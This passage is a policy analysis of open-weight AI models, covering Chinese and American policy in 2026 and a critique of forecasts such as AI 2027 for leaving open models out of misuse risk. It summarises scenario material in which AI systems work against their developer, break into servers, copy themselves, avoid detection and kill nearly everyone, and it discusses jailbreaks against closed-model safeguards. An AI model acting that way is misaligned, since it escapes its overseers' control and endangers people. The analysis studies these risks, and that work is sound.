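Chip controls would probably slow Chinese developers. They are less suited to keeping a particular dangerous ability out of open models because, as Toner argues, the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Amodei similarly describes chip controls as a direct answer to authoritarian power but only an indirect answer to misuse.

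### China's position

Official Chinese policy favours open models. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source communities, and state media present openness as a way to share technology with other countries. Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* quotes Chinese experts who argue that American restrictions would be hard to enforce and would hurt the American companies that use the models. Beijing also rejects the accusations of unfair distillation. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing warned on 27 July that it would retaliate against American penalties.

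China's 2023 rules on generative AI bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including services that run on open models. The rules largely don't cover a developer that publishes weights for people abroad.

China's policy on open releases could change, since criminals in China can use a published model as easily as anyone else. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, which shows that Chinese developers do not always publish their best work, but commercial reasons could explain that decision just as well as government pressure. Because Chinese companies produce most of the leading open models, a Chinese limit on releases would slow the spread of new capabilities far more than an American ban on using those models.

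### American policy in December 2026

American companies use Chinese open models widely. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report published in November. According to the report, such data may greatly understate the models' use, because OpenRouter cannot count requests to models that companies run themselves. But OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since many businesses buy closed models directly from their developers.

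The report's case studies show why companies use open models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model from Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb valued being able to fully adapt open models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. DoorDash treats everything the model produces as untrusted and checks that the model files are authentic. Uren finds the report vague about specific security dangers and thinks the greater risk is that American companies have no good domestic alternative.

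The two House committee chairs behind the report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also want American developers of open models to get more computing power. The administration is considering a milder rule that would require companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. A procurement ban could protect sensitive government systems from a hidden backdoor, and disclosure would show how dependent companies have become on Chinese models, but attackers could still use the models under either rule.

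Congress has also advanced Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. Warnings could help businesses choose a safer model, but businesses would learn little about what a model can do from a warning based only on its developer's nationality.

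The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving closed developers the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to work together against distillation and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The requirements would apply only to companies that chose to accept the bargain. The institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

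The White House still supports open weights. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed NVIDIA's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Six American companies, including Meta, which publishes open weights, have signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. No Chinese company is among the signatories named. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

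Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, so the new Congress may change course in January. Any bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Trahan is already rewriting another bill that she and Obernolte drafted, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand the reporting of safety incidents. Stricter rules like these could change how American developers prepare and release their models, but they would not apply to copies of K3 and GLM-5.3 already on private machines.

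## Do forecasts that leave out open models understate risk?

Four widely read forecasts of AI's near future give open-weight models little or no role. Andrew Dickson argues that this leads them to understate the danger. The evidence mostly supports him on deliberate misuse, at least for the period when open models can already help attackers and closed models are not yet strong enough to stop those attackers. The omission matters much less if AI progress becomes extremely fast, or if the main danger is a closed system far more capable than any open model.

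### What the four forecasts contain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast, is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research while a Chinese rival trails by a few months. It has two endings, which depend on what a committee decides in October 2027 about a system that seems to be working against the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it rebuilds its systems so that researchers can follow their reasoning, and people keep control of them.

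Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, by the pseudonymous joshc, also focus on a few leading laboratories and governments. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" is an essay about the risks of the next few years and possible defences. It appeared on 26 January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

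| Forecast | Role of open models |
|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Brief mentions in several sections, and a prediction that they will fall further behind |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | None |
| *AI 2027* | One open-weight model in early 2026; the words "open source" once, as something activists talk about |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | None |

Dickson is the source for every row except the one on *AI 2027*. He covered the first three forecasts in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* and Amodei's essay in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*.

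His claim that *AI 2027* never mentions open models is slightly wrong. Early in the scenario's 2026, several public models match or beat the one OpenBrain offered in late 2025, and one of them is open-weight. That implies a lag of only a few months, which is close to what researchers measured in the real 2026. But no open model appears after that, although the main story continues until 2030.

"AI 2027" does consider what could happen if a model's weights escaped. In its July 2027 section, outside testers fine-tune a small OpenBrain model on public information about biological weapons, and it becomes alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government thinks that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The public is safe only because the model resists jailbreaks and runs on OpenBrain's own servers. OpenBrain had removed the dangerous information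 from the training data, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write in the notes to the web edition that putting it back is relatively simple.

An open model of the same ability would have neither protection. With a lag of four to seven months, it would arrive between November 2027 and February 2028. The scenario does not cover what would happen then.

Dickson complains that none of these forecasts explains why open models would disappear. *AI 2027* contains two possible reasons, though it does not connect them with open models. In its scenario, the Chinese government gradually merges the country's AI research into one project from mid-2026. In the slowdown ending, the American president in effect shuts down OpenBrain's five closest American rivals in November 2027. Few companies would then be left to publish a leading model. In reality, several Chinese companies were still competing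 to publish the best open models at the end of 2026.

### Dickson's argument

Dickson's case rests on five claims:

1. Companies will go on publishing models that trail the best closed ones by about a year or less.
2. Refusals, classifiers and account bans stop working once an attacker has the weights.
3. Open models reach people whom a closed developer would exclude. They include governments such as North Korea's and Iran's, which may never train a leading model but already have hackers, computers and weapons.
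4. An ability that is dangerous in a closed model is still dangerous when an open model acquires it later.
5. Nobody has proposed a workable defence against this, apart from something like global surveillance.

He concludes that a forecaster should either explain why open models will disappear or describe what people will do with them. He does not ask forecasters to make open models the main storyline.

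The events of 2026 support much of this. Criminals and spies used open models, and companies kept publishing them, though not always the companies Dickson expected. He relied partly on Meta's commitment to openness, but Meta did not return to large open releases until October 2026, and Chinese developers led in the meantime.

Software fixes, DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment help, so the claim that surveillance is the only defence is too strong. But none of them is complete, and some are barely in place.

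Dickson also thinks Amodei's essay gives too much weight to chip controls as a defence against authoritarian governments. He argues that China has already built AI-powered surveillance despite the controls, and that other authoritarian governments can use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Only the second point concerns open weights, because China can train its own models whether or not anyone publishes them, while a poorer government may depend on what it can download.

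### The mirror-life example

Dickson's clearest example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such organisms could spread with little to stop them, because immune systems might not recognise them. In the slowdown ending, researchers in February 2028 ask a closed model, Safer-3, for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for a mirror organism that would probably destroy the biosphere.

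If open models lag by one year, Dickson points out, almost anyone could have the same plans by February 2029. He used a year because that was Epoch AI's estimate when he wrote. The lags of four to seven months that AISI measured in 2026 bring the date forward:

| Lag | Date of a matching open model | Situation in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2028 | Closed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) has existed for about two months, and the United States and China are building weapons |
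| 7 months | September 2028 | The two countries have a treaty and are starting to replace their chips with ones that run only approved AI |
| 12 months | February 2029 | The chip replacement may be nearly complete |

The shorter lag strengthens Dickson's example, because the open model arrives before most of the new chips. The chips might not stop the model even if they came first. The treaty requires only that most computing power run approved AI, so the two governments do not look for every old chip. An attacker might need only a single eight-chip server, which is already enough to run Kimi K3.

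The example is weaker as a prediction of harm. Someone with plans for a mirror organism still has to make it, and the novices in the Boston trial mostly failed to make even a harmless virus. The example also assumes that the lag, which has been measured mainly in hacking, is the same in an extremely advanced form of biology. And all the dates come from a story, so they can be used to check whether the story is consistent, but not to predict when such a model will exist.

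### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner expected open models to matter less because leading laboratories were making nearly all the progress in training methods and had stopped publishing it. He expected the gap between open and closed models to change "fairly dramatically in the next couple years" and predicted "far more divergence" between them.

The gap between open and closed models changed little from 2024 to 2026. It may have widened slightly, according to Epoch's figures, or narrowed, according to AISI's.

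Aschenbrenner was right that the leading laboratories would keep their methods secret, but he seems to have underestimated how well others could catch up without those methods. His prediction could still come true if the leading companies stop releasing their best models. So far, though, it has not been a good reason to leave open models out of a forecast.

### Kokotajlo's replies

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Dickson in the comments under the 2025 essay and said several times that he was not confident.

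He first argued that few groups want to build an extremely deadly virus, so although open models might help somewhat, they would have few people to help. He also argued that the models would not be able to build one alone before 2028. He said he would worry much more if Dickson could show him, for example, ten groups that would love to make such a virus and lacked only the expertise a model could provide. Dickson did not name any and instead turned to the years after 2027.

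This is a good reply for biology up to 2027. By Righetti's rough guesses, Kokotajlo's ten would-be attackers would appear within about two years only if models removed the knowledge barrier almost completely. The reply doesn't work for hacking, where attackers are already plentiful and some use open models.

Kokotajlo also rejected Dickson's worry about drone assassinations. An assassin can fly the drone by hand, using a fibre-optic cable if the target has jammers. A self-steering drone would use a small image-recognition model, not a large language model. He is probably right that open-weight language models do little to change this risk.

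#### Is a year-old model irrelevant?

Kokotajlo next argued that a year's lag "means irrelevance" during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Dickson asked for research to support this. Kokotajlo said that it depended on how fast progress would be and referred him to the scenario's own research. He added that he would not trust a survey because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question.

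The arithmetic works within the scenario. By September 2027, OpenBrain's systems have made research on training methods about 50 times as fast. If that pace continued, an open model four months behind would be missing

4 months × 50 = 200 months, or nearly 17 years, of progress at the old rate.

Such a model would be no less able to help someone make a virus after a better one appeared, even though it would have no chance in a direct contest with the best closed systems. The better model reduces the danger only if someone uses it for defence, so anyone making the argument about speed also has to explain who would stop the attackers.

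One of Kokotajlo's co-authors, Scott Alexander, makes a similar comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He estimates that open models lag closed ones by a year or two, and that the intelligence explosion will take about as long. When closed models pass human ability, open models would be only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. He thinks some would-be terrorists might get a small boost from such a model, but not easy access to superintelligence.

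If open models lagged by four to seven months, then at the end of 2027 they would instead match OpenBrain's systems from May to August of that year. By then OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer, and possibly the small model whose weights the government is anxious to keep from terrorists. Even with a lag of a full year, open models would match a system that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as able to give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. Alexander would still be right that open models could not compete with superintelligence, but they would be considerably more dangerous than he assumed.

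The speed itself is very uncertain. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything in about a year. The authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They also write that their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later than the one in the story. The table shows each lag as a percentage of the time this transition takes:

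| Lag | Transition of 2.4 months | Transition of 12 months | Transition of 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 167% | 33% | 7% |
| 7 months | 292% | 58% | 12% |
| 12 months | 500% | 100% | 20% |

If the lag is longer than the transition, the transition is over before open models reach the level at which it began. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest in that case. In a five-year transition with a four-month lag, open models would stay close behind for almost the whole period. The calculation assumes a constant lag, but the lag could grow if companies kept their best systems for internal research, as Alexander expects them to.

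#### Would stronger systems stop the attackers?

Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI would be available to defend against misuse of open models by the time they caught up with OpenBrain's February 2027 model. He wrote that a minor laboratory might release an open equivalent at some point in 2028, though even that was not guaranteed. By then, "an army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the armed forces. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably detect any terrorist group building a biological weapon. If a group did make mirror life in mid-2028, the AI systems would have a way to stop it, or at least to protect people while the biosphere suffered.

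He would also expect the race ending to include pre-emptive attacks on terrorists and rival companies that posed a real threat. He said the authors left this out because they had little space and it did not seem worth discussing.

The reply holds only if open models lag far behind closed ones. If they trailed by four to seven months, an open equivalent of the February 2027 model would appear between June and September 2027. OpenBrain's staff had found that this model could break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. In the race ending, senior officials do not get OpenBrain's strongest system until December 2027, and it does not direct factories and weapons production until 2028. For at least three to six months, anyone with enough hardware could therefore run a model that OpenBrain had judged too dangerous to release, while the army of superintelligences that Kokotajlo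 relies on was not yet available.

OpenBrain's secrecy might delay open developers, since they could not distil the unreleased model. But in the scenario, other American companies release systems in July 2027 that approach what OpenBrain had in January. In reality, GLM-5.3 nearly matched the restricted Mythos Preview on exploit building after about four months. Secrecy alone would probably not justify leaving open models out of Kokotajlo's account.

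Defence also depends on physical work. A superintelligent system might design a treatment in hours, but people or robots would have to make and deliver it. The scenario includes enormous robot factories by mid-2028, so defence could be much faster in that world than it is today. It would be slower if the dangerous open model came before the factories.

### Surveillance as the answer

Dickson argues that Kokotajlo's defence requires the United States to watch most or all users of open models worldwide by about 2028, and to use force against some of them. He compares this to a milder version of the "high-tech panopticon" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined.

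In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If a black ball allowed small groups to cause mass destruction, society might have to catch every such group. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI software checks the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He treats this as an extreme possibility with obvious dangers, not as a plan for immediate use.

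Dickson asks why *AI 2027* never mentions surveillance on this scale if its authors expect it to prevent disaster. The slowdown ending does include a superintelligent government surveillance system in 2029, which "some would call dystopian" but is mostly limited to real crime. However, that system arrives later than Dickson thinks it would be needed, and *AI 2027* does not connect it with open models or describe how it would work in other countries. His criticism therefore still holds in a weaker form.

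He may also be reading too much into Kokotajlo's reply. Kokotajlo wrote about discovering terrorist groups, which would not necessarily mean watching everyone who uses an open model. Investigators could look for signs of a weapon, such as purchases of DNA and laboratory equipment. This would intrude on fewer people but miss more attackers, and missing even one could be disastrous if that person had a mirror organism.

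Dickson doubts that even superintelligence would let one country impose surveillance on the whole world, because other governments would have to agree or submit. He found that proposals for US-Chinese cooperation were still at the stage of reviving talks. He also says that models were already beginning to help with biological weapons in early 2026, while the superintelligences that were supposed to prevent such attacks did not exist. The evidence for that early help is weaker than he suggests, but the order of events is a problem for Kokotajlo, because even a strong defence can't stop attacks that happen before it exists.

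Amodei warns in his essay that governments could use AI surveillance to take away people's freedom permanently, and argues that some large-scale uses should count as crimes against humanity. Dickson agrees, but thinks that by leaving out open models Amodei avoids a hard choice between accepting a risk of catastrophe and accepting some of the surveillance he condemns. That choice arises only if less intrusive defences are inadequate. They may be adequate most of the time against software flaws, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure they would stop an organism that could destroy the biosphere.

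### What a slowdown would do

People usually propose slowing AI down to reduce the risk of losing control of it. Dickson accepts that this could work inside the leading laboratories, but argues that it could also increase the risk from less advanced abilities, because the world would have "longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman to arrive".

Righetti's estimates give a sense of the size of this effect. In his scenario with AI coaching and no added protections, the risk of an engineered epidemic is 1 per cent a year. If strong defences arrive after one year, the total risk is 1 per cent. If they take five years, it is

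1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the dangerous open model already exists and that nothing else improves while people wait. Both assumptions favour Dickson. A slowdown that began earlier could delay the dangerous model. People could also use the extra years to fix software, build stockpiles and make DNA suppliers check their orders, none of which requires superintelligence.

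How much a slowdown helps defenders depends on who slows down. If only the leading closed companies did, open developers would continue to catch up, and defenders would have a smaller advantage when a dangerous open model appeared. If open developers slowed down too, defenders would have more time before one appeared. *AI 2027* describes something closer to the first case. OpenBrain slows down for a few months to make its systems safer, and its Chinese rival catches up. If the rival had been publishing its weights, everyone else would have had access to a model at that level too.

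A slowdown after the release of a dangerous open model could therefore increase the risk of misuse even while reducing the risk of a takeover by closed systems. The forecasts include only one of these effects, so they do not let readers compare the two.

### A simple model with invented numbers

A short formula shows where the disagreement lies:

people helped = would-be attackers × share able to run the model × share not stopped.

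Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers. All of them can reach a closed model, but its safeguards stop 99 per cent. An equally capable open model has no such safeguards, but only 40 per cent of the attackers have the money and skill to run it.

| Case | Calculation | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1,000 × 100% × 1% | 10 |
| Open model, no outside defences | 1,000 × 40% × 100% | 400 |
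| Open model, outside defences stop 90% | 1,000 × 40% × 10% | 40 |

With these numbers, a forecast that considered only the closed model would count 10 people when the true figure was about 400. Defences outside the model would have to stop 97.5 per cent of the people running the open model to reduce the number to 10. The same defences would also stop some users of the closed model, so the open model would still be the larger source of risk.

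Kokotajlo's point about motives changes the first factor. With 10 would-be attackers instead of 1,000, every result in the table would be a hundred times smaller. The risk left out of the forecast would then be small, but it would still be most of the total. His point about superintelligent defenders changes the last factor, and could bring the open model's total close to zero if the defenders were good enough and arrived in time.

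Hardware affects the middle factor. If only 1 per cent of the attackers could run the open model, it would help 10 of them. A share that low is more plausible if the attack requires thousands of agents than if it requires a few hours of questions.

The quality of the closed model's safeguards matters just as much. If they stopped only half of the attackers, the closed model would already help 500 people, more than the open one could. The open model would then add fewer than 400, because some people could get help from either. This may be realistic for short requests, where a single jailbreak can be enough.

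People can also get help from a model and still fail, as the novices in the Boston trial found. The number of people who can run a model affects the risk only if the model gives useful help.

### When the omission matters little, or exaggerates the risk

A forecast about a misaligned superintelligence can leave out open models without changing much. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the systems that kill nearly everyone are closed and far ahead of anything the public could run. Adding an open model from a few months earlier would probably not save anyone, and any harm it caused first would not raise the final death toll. *AI 2027* focuses mainly on that danger, which explains some of what Dickson criticises.

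Yet an earlier disaster could change the rest of the story. A commenter on Dickson's 2025 essay argued that a virus would not have to end civilisation to affect the future of AI. If people knew that an open model had helped design the virus, civilian AI might suffer while governments kept developing AI in secret. In the race ending, the public stops listening to warnings in late 2027, partly because the biological weapons some people feared have not appeared. A single attack using an open model would make the public much less likely to stop listening.

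Forecasts that leave out open models could even overstate some risks. Open models might help defenders more than attackers, particularly where maintainers can fix software quickly. Dickson also values them as one of the few limits on the power of the leading laboratories. In the slowdown ending, some members of a small group that controls the strongest AI consider using it to take over the world. That plan might be harder to carry out if other people had models only a few months behind.

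Alexander doubts that open models could be an effective check on the people who control superintelligence, because they would be too far behind. But models too weak to compete with superintelligence could still help someone attack a hospital or make a virus. A moderate lag could therefore remove much of the political benefit of open models before it removed the danger of misuse.

Alexander did expect one danger, hacking, to affect open models early. He predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI-assisted biological weapons did, since there are more hackers than would-be terrorists and hackers don't need a laboratory. He thought governments would then press companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop publishing models until they could prevent misuse. His prediction about hacking fits 2026 well, but the one about government pressure has mostly been wrong so far. American officials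 discussed restrictions and dropped them for the time being, and the main Chinese developers kept publishing.

### Forecasts that include open models

Some later forecasts include open models. Amodei's July 2026 statement addressed them directly, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC predicted that open models would have Astra's hacking skills in about 2027. Haigh's forecast is much narrower than *AI 2027*, but organisations can plan around it and check next year whether it was right.

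Kokotajlo twice encouraged Dickson to write his own scenario, and suggested three pages would be enough. Dickson's 2026 essay explains in more detail why existing forecasts are incomplete, but does not offer a dated alternative. To settle more of the dispute, a dated scenario would need to specify when open models reach each dangerous ability, how many people try to use it, and which defences are working by then.
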